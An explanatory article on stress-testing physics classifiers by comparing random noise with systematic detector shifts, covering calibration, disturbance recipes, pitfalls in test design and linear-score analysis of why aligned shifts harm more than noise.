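# Systematic detector shifts and random noise as stress tests for machine-learning classifiers

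## Detectors, calibration and classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts measurements into classes, for example particle collisions into interesting and uninteresting ones, or machine vibrations into healthy and faulty. Many classifiers take their input from physical instruments, all of which make errors that can change over the months or years the classifier is in use. In a stress test, the tester deliberately disturbs the input data and counts how many more mistakes the classifier makes. The disturbance can be random noise, which differs from one measurement to the next, or a systematic shift, which moves every measurement the same way, as a miscalibrated instrument does. Most direct comparisons of the two come from particle physics, where simulation supplies many labelled examples and physicists study their instruments' errors closely.

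### From a collision to a list of numbers

ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, has several layers of sensors around the point where protons collide. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes them from the inside out. Charged particles first cross silicon sensors in a magnetic field, which typically register four hits per track in the innermost part and eight more in the next. Software joins the hits into tracks, and each track's curvature gives the particle's momentum. Calorimeters surround this tracking system. They are dense blocks that stop most particles and convert their energy into an electrical signal. Muons pass through the calorimeters and leave further hits in an outer set of chambers.

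An *event* is one recorded measurement, which here is a collision but elsewhere could be a single sensor reading or an image. Its *features* are the numbers that describe it to the classifier, such as energies, momenta and angles. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for the Particle Data Group, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) represent the readings of *d* sensors as a vector of *d* real numbers, whose components may have different units.

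Physicists calculate many features from other features, so an error in one measurement can spread. In *Systematic aware learning*, Estrade, Germain and colleagues (2019) rescaled the measured energy of a decaying tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron) in simulated Higgs boson events. This also changed the momentum imbalance of each event and several calculated masses, so 8 of the 29 features changed in total. The rescaling also changed which events were in the sample, because the data set kept only events with a tau energy above 22 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy). Even a classifier that ignored all 8 affected features therefore gave a biased count until the team dropped the 22 GeV requirement.

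### Calibration

A calorimeter produces an electrical signal, which has to be calibrated to give an energy. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines calibration as a two-step operation. One first compares the instrument's readings with standards of known value, then uses that comparison to turn later readings into results. The outcome may be as simple as a number to add or a factor to multiply by. For a calorimeter, the central factor is the *energy scale*, which converts the raw response into energy. If it is 1% too high, every measured energy is 1% too high.

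Physicists calibrate particle detectors using particles with well-known properties. The ATLAS Collaboration calibrates electron energies and muon momenta with the Z boson, which can decay into a pair of electrons or a pair of muons. The mass calculated from the pair should peak at the known mass of the Z, and a peak 1% too low points to measured energies about 1% too low. Jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, are harder to calibrate. ATLAS calibrates them by combining corrections from simulation with measurements on real collisions.

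### Random and systematic error

The third edition of JCGM's metrology vocabulary divides measurement error into two components, random and systematic, which add up to the total error. When a measurement is repeated, random error varies unpredictably, while systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages to zero. At its *28th Meeting* (2026), JCGM agreed to put the final draft of a fourth edition to a vote of its member organisations.

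Two kitchen scales, each holding 500 g of flour, illustrate the difference between random noise and a systematic shift. The first scale's display flickers between 497, 504, 501 and 498 g, which average 500 g. The second always reads 50 g high, so even a thousand readings average 550 g. Comparing the second scale once with a known weight reveals the offset, and subtracting 50 g removes it. No fixed subtraction can correct a single reading from the first scale, because its error varies unpredictably. In JCGM terminology, the first scale has good trueness but poor precision, the second has the reverse, and accuracy depends on both.

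Whether an error counts as random or systematic can depend on the time period considered. Suppose technicians recalibrate a detector every month, and each calibration misses the true energy scale by a small, unpredictable amount. The error is the same for every event within a month, but over ten years it varies randomly from one calibration to the next. JCGM distinguishes measurements repeated over a short period from those repeated over an extended period, which may include new calibrations. The short period is usually what matters for a classifier, because all the events it sorts between two calibrations share the same error.

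Random errors have several physical causes. Amplifiers add electronic noise to every signal. Detectors also have finite resolution. For example, two electrons of the same energy produce slightly different particle showers in a calorimeter, and so slightly different readings. Rounding in the digital readout adds a small further error.

Systematic errors arise from faults in the instrument itself. The energy scale may be wrong from the start. Radiation and age can weaken a sensor's response, and a change of temperature can alter the gain of its electronics. A tracking layer that sits a few micrometres from its assumed position shifts all its hits in the same direction. Some of these faults grow slowly. JCGM defines *instrumental drift* as a gradual change in readings caused by the instrument's own properties, excluding the effect of any recognised outside influence. *Drift*, a handbook page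 from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word more loosely for any slow change in a gauge's response, and lists heat building up inside the instrument as a frequent cause.

Some causes contribute to both random noise and systematic shifts. Pile-up, the overlap of several proton collisions in one recording, adds stray energy that varies from event to event, and the average amount rises and falls with beam intensity.

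Calibration removes known systematic errors. The remaining error has an unknown sign, and experimenters can only bound its size. Physicists treat such an uncertain quantity as a *nuisance parameter*, which affects the result but is not itself of interest. *Uncertainties in the era of ML* (Ghosh, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the jet energy scale as an example. Experimenters often measure such a parameter separately and use that measurement to constrain it in the final analysis.

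### Scores, thresholds and efficiencies

A trained classifier assigns each event a *score*, which is higher the more the event resembles the class of interest. Physicists call that class *signal* and everything else *background*. With a common training method, the score approximates the probability that the event is signal. Duarte and colleagues point out that this holds only for the mix of classes in the training sample. If half the training events were signal but only one in a million real events is, the probability that a real event with a score of 0.8 is signal is far below 80%.

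To get a yes-or-no answer, the user picks a *threshold* and accepts every event that scores above it. Particle physicists call this choice a working point. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the *decision boundary*, which is typically a curve when there are two features and a surface in a higher-dimensional space when there are more.

The following invented counts describe a classifier's scores for 100 signal events and 1,000 background events.

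| Score | Signal events | Background events |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 150 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier accepts 70 of the 100 signal events and 50 of the 1,000 background events, so its *signal efficiency* is 70% and its *background efficiency* is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the signal efficiency to 90% but also raises the background efficiency to 20%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one efficiency against the other for every possible threshold.

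The area under this curve, the *ROC AUC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores above a randomly chosen background event, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The table gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. The signal event is in a higher row in 82,500 of them, and both events are in the same row in another 14,500. Counting half of these ties gives 82,500 + 7,250 = 89,750, or an AUC of about 0.90.

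AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a fault halved every score, an AUC of 0.90 would not change, but no event would pass a threshold of 0.8. Two people who test the same classifier under the same disturbance can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reports the AUC and the other reports the efficiencies at a fixed threshold.

### Training on one instrument, use on another

A classifier is trained on events whose class is already known. The training program computes a single number, the loss, that measures how far the classifier's scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the classifier's parameters step by step to reduce it. In a search for a new particle no labelled real events exist, as Estrade and colleagues observe, so physicists train on simulated ones. The ATLAS Collaboration passes its simulated collisions through a model of the full detector and then through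 the same reconstruction software as real data. In other fields the training data are often real but come from an earlier state of the instrument or from another unit of the same type. In either case the classifier is fitted to *nominal* conditions, and the instrument that later supplies its data may have shifted away from them.

Duarte and colleagues call such a mismatch domain shift and distinguish two of its consequences. A flawed training sample may produce a classifier that performs worse than it could have, which loses some sensitivity but does not by itself make a measurement wrong. The greater danger is that efficiencies measured on simulation do not apply to the real data.

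The table shows how this happens. A physicist who uses the threshold of 0.8 expects 50 background events to pass, counts 120 accepted events in total, subtracts 50 and reports 70 signal events. Now suppose that the real detector differs slightly from the simulated one and 60 background events pass. The count becomes 130 and the reported signal 80, which is 14% too high. Estrade and colleagues write this relative systematic error as

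(*s*<sub>z</sub> + *b*<sub>z</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>) / *s*<sub>0</sub>,

where *s* and *b* are the accepted signal and background counts, the subscript 0 marks nominal conditions and *z* the disturbed ones. The ordinary statistical error of the count is √(*s*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>0</sub>) / *s*<sub>0</sub>, about 16% in this case. A hundred times more data would shrink the statistical error to 1.6% and leave the systematic error at 14%.

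Retraining the classifier whenever the instrument changes is often impractical. The hardest case is the trigger of a collider experiment, which selects the collisions to keep in real time. At ATLAS, proton bunches cross 40 million times a second. Custom electronics keep about 100,000 of these crossings, and software reduces them to about 3,000 for storage. At such rates, even a small change in background efficiency matters. *Robust Quantum Machine Learning for Collider Event Selection under Detector Variability* (Brown, Spannowsky and Williams, 2026) lists radiation damage, ageing hardware, changing calibrations and changing pile-up among the causes of distortion in a trigger's input while it runs.

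For analyses of stored data, physicists can measure the mismatch afterwards and correct for it. They calculate a *scale factor*, the ratio of a classifier's efficiency in real data to its efficiency in simulation. According to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), nearly every analysis that relies on classifying jets at ATLAS or CMS, the other large general-purpose detector, applies such factors. Measuring them requires a sample of known composition that does not depend on the classifier under test. To check GN2, a neural network that identifies jets from bottom quarks, the ATLAS Collaboration selected events with one electron, one muon and exactly two jets. Pairs of top quarks can produce this pattern when they decay, and each top quark nearly always yields a bottom quark. The collaboration then used a fit to estimate the mix of jet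 types and GN2's efficiency together. For data from 2022 and 2023, the scale factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and the range of GN2 scores.

*Search for a new heavy resonance decaying to a top quark* (2026) reports scale factors in the same range for the signal efficiency of a different jet classifier, and from 0.7 to 1.2 for the rate at which it accepts the wrong jets. Both sets vary with the jet's momentum and the year of data-taking. Uncorrected differences of this size can spoil a measurement. Scale factors also correct for errors in the simulated physics of the collisions, so they do not isolate the detector's contribution to the mismatch.

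A stress test isolates the effect of detector errors on a classifier. The tester applies one disturbance of known form and size to nominal events and keeps the classifier and its threshold fixed. A 5% energy error, for example, can be random, with a separate fluctuation of typically 5% for each event, or systematic, with every event's energy 5% too high. Comparing the two at equal size tests which harms a trained classifier more, and under what conditions.

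## How random and systematic disturbances are built

To compare random noise with a systematic shift, researchers need several disturbed copies of the same test data that differ only in the form of the disturbance. Yang, Roe and Zhu (2006) give five recipes for such copies in *Studies of Stability and Robustness for Artificial Neural Networks*. They used simulated events from MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab in the United States. Its detector is a tank of 800 tons of mineral oil surrounded by light sensors, and software turns the sensor signals into 322 features per event. The team picked 30 of these features by name, without considering how well each separates signal from background. They trained their classifiers on nominal events and disturbed only the test events.

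### The five recipes

Every recipe multiplies each feature by a factor close to 1. In the table below, *V*<sub>ij</sub> is the nominal value of feature *j* in event *i*, and *sf* sets the size of the disturbance. Yang and colleagues used sizes from 1% to 10%. The last two columns show each recipe applied at 10% to two invented events whose features are an energy in GeV, a track length in centimetres and an angle in degrees.

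| Recipe | New value | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | *V*<sub>ij</sub> | 100, 200, 40 | 60, 150, 20 |
| Gaussian smearing | *V*<sub>ij</sub> (1 + *sf* · *R*<sub>ij</sub>), *R*<sub>ij</sub> Gaussian | 105, 176, 41.2 | 55.2, 156, 23 |
| Random signs | *V*<sub>ij</sub> (1 + *sf* · *R*<sub>ij</sub>), *R*<sub>ij</sub> = +1 or −1 | 110, 180, 44 | 54, 135, 22 |
| All up | *V*<sub>ij</sub> (1 + *sf*) | 110, 220, 44 | 66, 165, 22 |
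| All down | *V*<sub>ij</sub> (1 − *sf*) | 90, 180, 36 | 54, 135, 18 |
| Mixed shift | *V*<sub>ij</sub> (1 + *sf* · *R*<sub>j</sub>), *R*<sub>j</sub> = +1 or −1 | 110, 180, 44 | 66, 135, 22 |

Gaussian smearing uses a new random number for every feature of every event. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so at a setting of 10% about a third of the changes exceed 10% and one in twenty exceeds 20%. The table uses draws of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 for event A, and −0.8, 0.4 and 1.5 for event B.

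The random-sign recipe also makes a new draw each time, but it changes every feature by exactly 10%. Yang and colleagues call this "shifting randomly". It is still random noise, because the changes average to zero and differ from event to event. Their results with it were comparable to those with Gaussian smearing.

For a mixed shift, the tester draws one sign per feature and keeps it for all events. In the example, the signs are up for energy, down for track length and up for angle. Event A has the same values under random signs and under the mixed shift, so a single event is not enough to tell which method was used. The results differ only for event B, whose energy falls to 54 GeV under random signs but must rise to 66 GeV under the mixed shift.

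Unlike a uniform shift, a mixed shift can also change the ratios between features within an event. Event A has 0.50 GeV of energy per centimetre of track. Moving all features up by 10% leaves this ratio at 0.50, whereas the mixed shift raises it by 22%, to 0.61. The ratio rises by the same 22% in event B and every other event. With 30 features, there are about a billion possible sign patterns, and each draw tests only one, so the result of a mixed-shift test can depend on the draw.

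### Common and event-by-event parts

All five recipes are special cases of one formula. The relative change of feature *j* in event *i* is

*d*<sub>ij</sub> = *c*<sub>j</sub> + *r*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *c*<sub>j</sub> is common to all events and *r*<sub>ij</sub> is a new random draw, with mean zero, for each event. Gaussian smearing and random signs have no common part. The uniform and mixed shifts have nothing else. A real instrument usually has both, since a miscalibrated calorimeter is also a noisy one.

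The two parts differ in how strongly they correlate the errors of different events. Barlow (2017), in *Combining Experiments with Systematic Errors*, considers measurements that each have an independent error with standard deviation *σ* and also share an unknown offset with standard deviation *S*. Each measurement then has variance *σ*² + *S*², and any two of them have covariance *S*². The correlation between their errors is therefore

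*S*² / (*σ*² + *S*²).

Barlow's example has *S* = 5 and *σ* = 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.99. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* derives the same behaviour for a common offset, with the correlation close to zero when the independent errors dominate and approaching one when the offset dominates. The average of *n* such measurements has variance *S*² + *σ*²/*n*, so taking more measurements reduces only the second term.

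Errors can also be correlated across the features of one event, which gives four combinations.

| | Each feature has its own direction | Features move together |
|---|---|---|
| New draw for every event | Gaussian smearing, random signs | Correlated noise |
| Same for every event | Mixed shift | All up, all down |

*Towards energy-insensitive and robust neutron/gamma classification* (2025) examines correlated noise, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Its classifier tells neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of the electrical pulse from a radiation detector. One test adds white noise, which is independent at each point of the pulse. Another filters the noise first, so that neighbouring points fluctuate together. Both tests use the same noise level, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the signal's peak, so any difference in the outcome comes from the correlation.

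Real calibration errors seldom fit into one cell of the table. *Jet energy scale and resolution measured in proton-proton collisions* (2020) breaks the uncertainty of the ATLAS jet energy scale into 125 terms. Many of them depend on the jet's momentum, its direction or both, so one calibration error can affect two jets in the same event differently. Merging all the terms into a single parameter would treat the errors of all jets as fully correlated, which the collaboration considers unrealistic. It instead supplies reduced sets of terms, including one with 23 and one with 30, that preserve most of the correlations. A test that raises every jet energy by 5% simplifies real calibration errors by shifting all jets together.

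### Additive and multiplicative disturbances

Yang and colleagues use only multiplicative disturbances, which change each value in proportion to its size. An additive disturbance changes every value by the same amount, like a kitchen scale that always reads 50 g high. An error in the energy scale is multiplicative, while electronic noise is mostly additive.

Whether a disturbance is additive or multiplicative determines which combinations of measurements cancel a common error. As *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* explains, a common offset cancels in the difference between two readings and adds up in their sum. A common factor cancels in a ratio but not in a difference. A multiplicative disturbance leaves a reading of zero unchanged, whereas an additive one changes it.

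Radiation epidemiologists use a formula that covers both distinctions, common against independent and additive against multiplicative. Zhang, Preston and colleagues (2017), in *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, studied the effect of dose errors on cancer risk estimates for workers at the Mayak plutonium plant in Russia. Some inputs to such dose calculations apply to many people at once, so an error in one of them changes all their doses together. The model relates a true dose *X*<sub>i</sub> to its estimate *Z*<sub>i</sub>:

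*X*<sub>i</sub> = *ε*<sub>SM</sub> *ε*<sub>M,i</sub> *Z*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>SA</sub> + *ε*<sub>A,i</sub>.

The subscript S marks errors that everyone shares, M marks multiplicative errors, which average 1, and A marks additive errors, which average 0. An extended version has another factor that stays the same across all of a worker's years but differs between workers. The counterpart in a detector is a calibration error that lasts from one recalibration to the next.

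The noise of a calorimeter has additive and multiplicative components too. For a jet with momentum *p* transverse to the beam, *Jet energy scale and resolution measured in proton-proton collisions* gives the relative resolution as

*σ*(*p*) / *p* = *N*/*p* ⊕ *S*/√*p* ⊕ *C*.

The symbol ⊕ means squaring the terms, adding them and taking the square root, which is how independent random errors combine. *N* stands for electronic noise and pile-up, whose absolute size hardly depends on the jet. If *N* were 3 GeV, it would be 15% of a 20 GeV jet but only 0.3% of a 1,000 GeV jet. *S*, which is unrelated to Barlow's *S*, describes statistical fluctuations in the energy that the shower deposits. *C* is a constant percentage, partly due to uneven response across the calorimeter, and dominates above about 400 GeV. A test that smears all jets by 5% therefore has the wrong energy dependence, since real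 noise is a larger fraction of the energy for low-energy jets.

Some tests compare an additive disturbance with a multiplicative one. In *Enhancing Photon Identification with Neural Network Methods*, Frid and Barak (2025) applied both to the cells of a simulated calorimeter. For the systematic shift, they multiplied all cell energies by one factor between 0.90 and 1.10. For the noise, they added Gaussian fluctuations of 10 or 20 MeV to every cell. They equate these noise levels to roughly 3% and 7% of the average cell energy, which they give as about 300 MeV. However, most cells are empty or nearly so, and the noise puts a false signal into empty cells, while a 5% scale error leaves them empty.

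The nominal simulation already contained noise, with a standard deviation of 13 MeV in the first layer of the calorimeter and 75 MeV in a deeper one. Because random errors add in quadrature, an extra 20 MeV of noise raises the total to about 24 MeV in the first layer but only to 78 MeV in the deeper one.

### What "the same size" means

The most direct way to match two disturbances is to give them the same root mean square (RMS) change in each feature, which is the square root of the squared change averaged over all events. All five recipes of Yang and colleagues do this, because each has a relative RMS of *sf*. The nominal setting of a test is not always its RMS, though. Brown and colleagues smear momenta with the formula *x*(1 + *λε*), where *ε* is Gaussian but confined to the range from −1 to 1. At *λ* = 10%, the RMS is 5.4% if the program redraws values outside that range and 7.2% if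 it moves them to the nearest limit, so neither version would be a fair match for a 10% shift.

The same percentage shift can disturb some features much more than others. If a gas temperature averages 300 kelvin and typically varies by 5 kelvin, a 5% shift moves it by 15 kelvin, three times its normal spread. For an energy that averages 50 GeV and varies by 25 GeV, a 5% shift is a tenth of the spread. In Celsius, the same gas temperature averages about 27 degrees, so a 5% shift moves it by only 1.3 degrees. For features with an arbitrary zero point, it makes more sense to measure the disturbance against the spread.

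A third option is to match disturbances by how plausible they are, for example by setting each to one standard deviation of its uncertainty. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest on measuring Higgs boson production with an imperfectly calibrated detector. The contest data have separate energy scales for tau leptons and for jets, each with an uncertainty of 1%. A 10% shift in either scale is therefore ten standard deviations, while a random error of 10% in one jet's energy is not unusual. Matching by uncertainty tests which error is the greater threat to a particular experiment, which can easily differ from the error a classifier tolerates less well when the two are matched by RMS.

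In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) tested a network that identifies the type of quark behind a jet. They rescaled its inputs to a standard deviation of 1, then added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, limiting each change to 25% of the original value. Their systematic shifts moved all features up or all down by between 0.05 and 0.25, with larger steps for features on which simulation and real data disagree more. These tests were enough to compare two ways of training the network, which was their purpose. Because the noise and the shifts were not matched in size, the tests do not show which would do more damage at equal size.

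### Practical traps

Disturbing each column of the data separately breaks the links between measured and calculated features and creates events that no detector could produce. For example, the mass calculated from two light particles is proportional to the square root of the product of their energies, so if one energy is 10% too high, the mass is 4.9% too high. Benato and colleagues therefore apply the calibration error to the measured momenta and recompute everything else.

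Recomputing can also change the direction of a shift. An event's momentum imbalance is the negative of the sum of all visible momenta, so Benato and colleagues correct it whenever they rescale a tau or a jet. If a tau with a momentum of 40 GeV gains 5%, or 2 GeV, an imbalance of 30 GeV falls to 28 GeV when it points in the same direction as the tau and grows to 32 GeV when it points the opposite way. The same upward error in the energy scale therefore raises this feature in some events and lowers it in others. None of the three systematic recipes of Yang and colleagues can reproduce this effect.

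Some studies do not recalculate features from the disturbed measurements. Yang and colleagues multiplied calculated features directly, including a reconstructed particle mass and the angle between two photons. Brown and colleagues smeared the momenta in their supervised test but left three calculated features at their nominal values. The classifier kept some undisturbed information, so the test may understate the harm. Stein and colleagues applied gradient-sign perturbations, which move each feature in the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, but did not update the jet features that depend on the changed track measurements.

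Disturbances can also produce physically impossible values. A fraction of 0.95 cannot rise by 10%, because it would exceed 1, and a jet cannot contain 3.3 tracks. Gaussian smearing of 50% would make about 2% of all energies negative. Brown and colleagues reasonably set negative momenta to zero, but this changes only the low values, so it raises the average and gives the noise a small systematic part.

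Missing values need separate treatment. In the contest data, −25 marks a quantity that does not exist, such as the momentum of a second jet in an event with only one. Multiplying it by 1.1 gives −27.5, a value that does not occur in the training data. Brown and colleagues' data contain zeros for absent particles, and the team did not smear these entries, to avoid creating artificial particles.

Selection thresholds can also cause problems, as the 22 GeV requirement did for Estrade and colleagues. The contest's simulated taus and jets start at about 23 GeV. A scale factor of 1.1 would move this lower edge to 25.3 GeV, and contestants could work out the hidden factor from the edge's position. The organisers therefore discard taus and jets below 26 GeV after applying the shift, and do the same in the nominal data.

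Finally, the tester has to freeze the preprocessing. Most classifiers receive standardised features, from which a program has subtracted the training mean *μ* before dividing by the training standard deviation *s*. If the program recalculates both from test data that are 5% too high, the result is

(1.05*x* − 1.05*μ*) / (1.05*s*) = (*x* − *μ*) / *s*,

and the shift has vanished. Random noise would survive the same mistake, so the comparison would wrongly favour the shift. Brown and colleagues avoided this by keeping the constants from the training sample.

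### Smearing under other names

A test's description does not always match its formula. Brown and colleagues motivate their work with calibration drift and call their tests a "domain shift", but they apply only zero-mean smearing. This does change the input distribution by widening it. A drifting energy scale would instead move all energies in the same direction, and their results do not cover that case.

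Smearing can represent a systematic error when the amount of noise is uncertain. *A new calibration method for charm jet identification* (2021) reports that jet energies in the CMS detector fluctuate more in real data than in simulation. CMS physicists smeared the simulated energies to match and counted the uncertainty of that smearing as systematic. If the simulated resolution were 10% and the real one 12%, the extra smearing would need to be 6.6%, because 10² + 6.6² ≈ 12². *Search for a top-philic heavy resonance in association with top quarks* (2026) also lists the jet energy scale and resolution together as its dominant experimental uncertainties.

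In some cases, the error in each event is random, but the width of the error distribution is wrong for all events. Benato and colleagues build this into the contest data with a parameter that adds noise to the momentum imbalance. The parameter is fixed for a whole data set, while the noise differs from event to event.

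## What noise and shifts do to a fixed decision boundary

A disturbance causes a mistake when it moves an event's score across the threshold. How often this happens depends on how far the score moves, and that distance is easiest to calculate for a classifier that adds up weighted features.

### A linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each feature *x*<sub>j</sub> by a fixed weight *w*<sub>j</sub> and adds the products. With *d* features, the score is

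*w*·*x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub>.

Suppose each feature has its own random error with standard deviation *s*. Feature *j* then contributes an error of standard deviation *s*|*w*<sub>j</sub>| to the score. Independent errors add in quadrature, so the disturbance spreads the score by

*s* √(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>²).

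A systematic shift of the same size instead moves every feature by *s*, up or down. If features with positive weights move up and features with negative weights move down, all the contributions have the same sign, and the score rises by

*s* (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>d</sub>|).

An aligned shift moves the score further than any other shift of size *s*. The movement is at least equal to the spread from noise, when the classifier uses only one feature, and at most √*d* times that spread, when all weights have the same size. It can be larger than the spread because the effects of an aligned shift add up across features, while random errors partly cancel.

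As an example, a classifier might use 100 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.2 for signal and −0.2 for background. A threshold at zero on a single feature would misclassify 42% of events. Summing the features with equal weights of 0.1 gives a score with a mean of +2 for signal and −2 for background, and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero on this score misclassifies only 2.3% of each class.

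Independent noise of 0.1 per feature adds a spread of 0.1 × √(100 × 0.1²) = 0.1 to the score. Adding this in quadrature to the nominal spread of 1 gives 1.005, so the error rate hardly changes. A uniform shift of +0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score per feature, or 1 across all 100 features, which is half the distance from the average background score to the threshold.

The table gives results for several disturbances of 0.1 per feature. The mean error is the average of the two error rates and equals the total error rate if both classes are equally common.

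| Disturbance | Background accepted | Signal missed | Mean error | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% | 0.9977 |
| Independent noise | 2.33% | 2.33% | 2.33% | 0.9976 |
| Noise common to all features of an event | 7.86% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 0.9772 |
| All up | 15.87% | 0.13% | 8.00% | 0.9977 |
| All down | 0.13% | 15.87% | 8.00% | 0.9977 |
| 50 features up, 50 down | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% | 0.9977 |

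Independent noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.0 per feature to raise the mean error to 8.0%. That is ten times the size of the shift and as large as the features' natural variation.

The 5% energy-scale error described earlier shifts an energy that averages 50 GeV by 0.1 standard deviations and stretches its distribution by 5%, so a shift of this size is not extreme. If all 100 features shifted and stretched this way, the classifier would accept 14.7% of the background, close to the 15.9% in the table.

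### Where the factor of √d comes from

The uniform shift has a large effect because the features move together within each event. The disturbance need not be the same in every event. In the third row of the table, each event gets one random draw with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all 100 features move by that amount. The score's extra spread is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the mean error is almost the same as for the uniform shift.

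A shift that is identical in every event can have little effect if its signs do not match those of the weights. If a tester draws 100 signs at random, the score typically moves by about 0.1, no more than the spread from independent noise. It moves by more than 0.2 for only about 4% of the sign patterns, and only one pattern out of roughly 10<sup>30</sup> moves it by the full +1. A mixed-shift test with a few random draws will therefore almost never come near the worst case.

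*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ<sub>p</sub> and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the calculation above to more general weights. It compares the smallest shift that changes an event's class with the noise level at which a given small fraction of random draws does so. Up to a constant, the noise level divided by the shift equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the root of the summed squares. For weights that point in a random direction, this ratio approaches 0.8√*d* as the number of features *d* grows. With the 30 features that Yang and colleagues used, √*d* is about 5.5 and 0.8√*d* about 4.4, so a well-aligned shift should matter several times more than noise.

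Franceschi and colleagues also covered Gaussian noise with arbitrary correlations between features. Its effect depends on how much of its variance lies along the direction of the weights. A classifier tolerates noise that lies entirely in that direction no better than it tolerates a shift.

They tested their formula on a linear classifier for handwritten digits and on VGG-19, a deep neural network for photographs. They fitted a single constant, 0.72, on the digits. With the same constant, the formula closely predicted how much noise VGG-19 tolerated, although that network is far from linear.

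### Does having more features make a classifier more fragile?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded from the linear calculation that tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in the score, and that a simple linear classifier is therefore vulnerable if its input has enough features.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the undisturbed score also grows with the number of features. If the weights and typical feature values stay the same, the score and its change grow at the same rate, so their ratio is constant. To check this, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on 28 × 28 pixel images and then on versions enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the class of 99%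 of the digits took disturbances with a total length (the root of the summed squared changes) of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

Their objection is sound, but it applies only when each new feature is as informative as the old ones. If the 100-feature example grows to 400 features and each class mean stays at ±0.2, the average scores become ±4. A shift of +0.1 then raises the scores by 2, which is still half the distance to the threshold, and the classifier accepts 2.3% of the background. If the class means shrink to ±0.1, the average scores stay at ±2 and the nominal error stays at 2.3%, but the same shift moves the average background score to the threshold, and the classifier accepts half of the background. A shift is dangerous when it is comparable in size to the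 difference between the classes in each feature. Noise spreads the score by only 0.1 in either case.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with almost no fragility. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so changing its decision requires turning the right half grey, which is a real change to the image.

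### The most harmful direction

For a linear classifier, the most harmful shift follows the signs of the weights. In a nonlinear classifier, the same reasoning applies approximately over small distances, with the slope of the loss taking the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to define the gradient-sign perturbation

*η* = *ε* sign(∇<sub>x</sub> *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)),

where *J* is the loss, *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters, *x* for the event's features and *y* for its true class. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> *J* lists how fast the loss rises with each feature. Only its signs enter the formula, so every feature moves by exactly *ε*. For logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve, the formula gives the exact worst case among all changes of at most *ε* per feature.

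A gradient-sign perturbation differs from a systematic shift, even for a linear classifier, because it moves signal and background events in opposite directions. It raises the scores of background events and lowers those of signal events, since both changes increase the loss. In the 100-feature example with *ε* = 0.1, the average scores move from ±2 to ±1, both error rates become 15.9%, and the AUC falls to 0.92. A miscalibrated detector cannot shift events differently according to their true class, so no shift of this size can raise the mean error above 8.0%. The gradient-sign result is therefore an upper limit on the damage from such a shift.

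Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise will often have essentially no effect on a classifier, because its expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

### Shifts that cancel

A uniform shift of size *s* moves a linear score by *s*(*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>). Positive and negative weights offset each other, so the score does not move if the weights sum to zero. In the original example, suppose that 50 of the 100 features have means of −0.2 for signal and +0.2 for background. Their weights become −0.1, and the nominal error stays at 2.3%. Raising all features by 0.1 now adds 0.5 to every score through the features with positive weights and subtracts 0.5 through the others. The shift has no effect, so it does less harm than independent noise of 0.1, which raises the error slightly.

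The classifier is still vulnerable to a mixed shift that raises the first 50 features and lowers the others. That shift moves the score by the full 1. A tester who tries only uniform shifts would miss this vulnerability.

A shift parallel to the decision boundary does not change a linear classifier's predictions, because the weighted sum of the feature changes is zero. With 100 features, 99 independent directions are parallel to the boundary and only one is perpendicular to it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that, for image classifiers too, moving inputs in a direction along which the boundary is flat does not materially affect their class.

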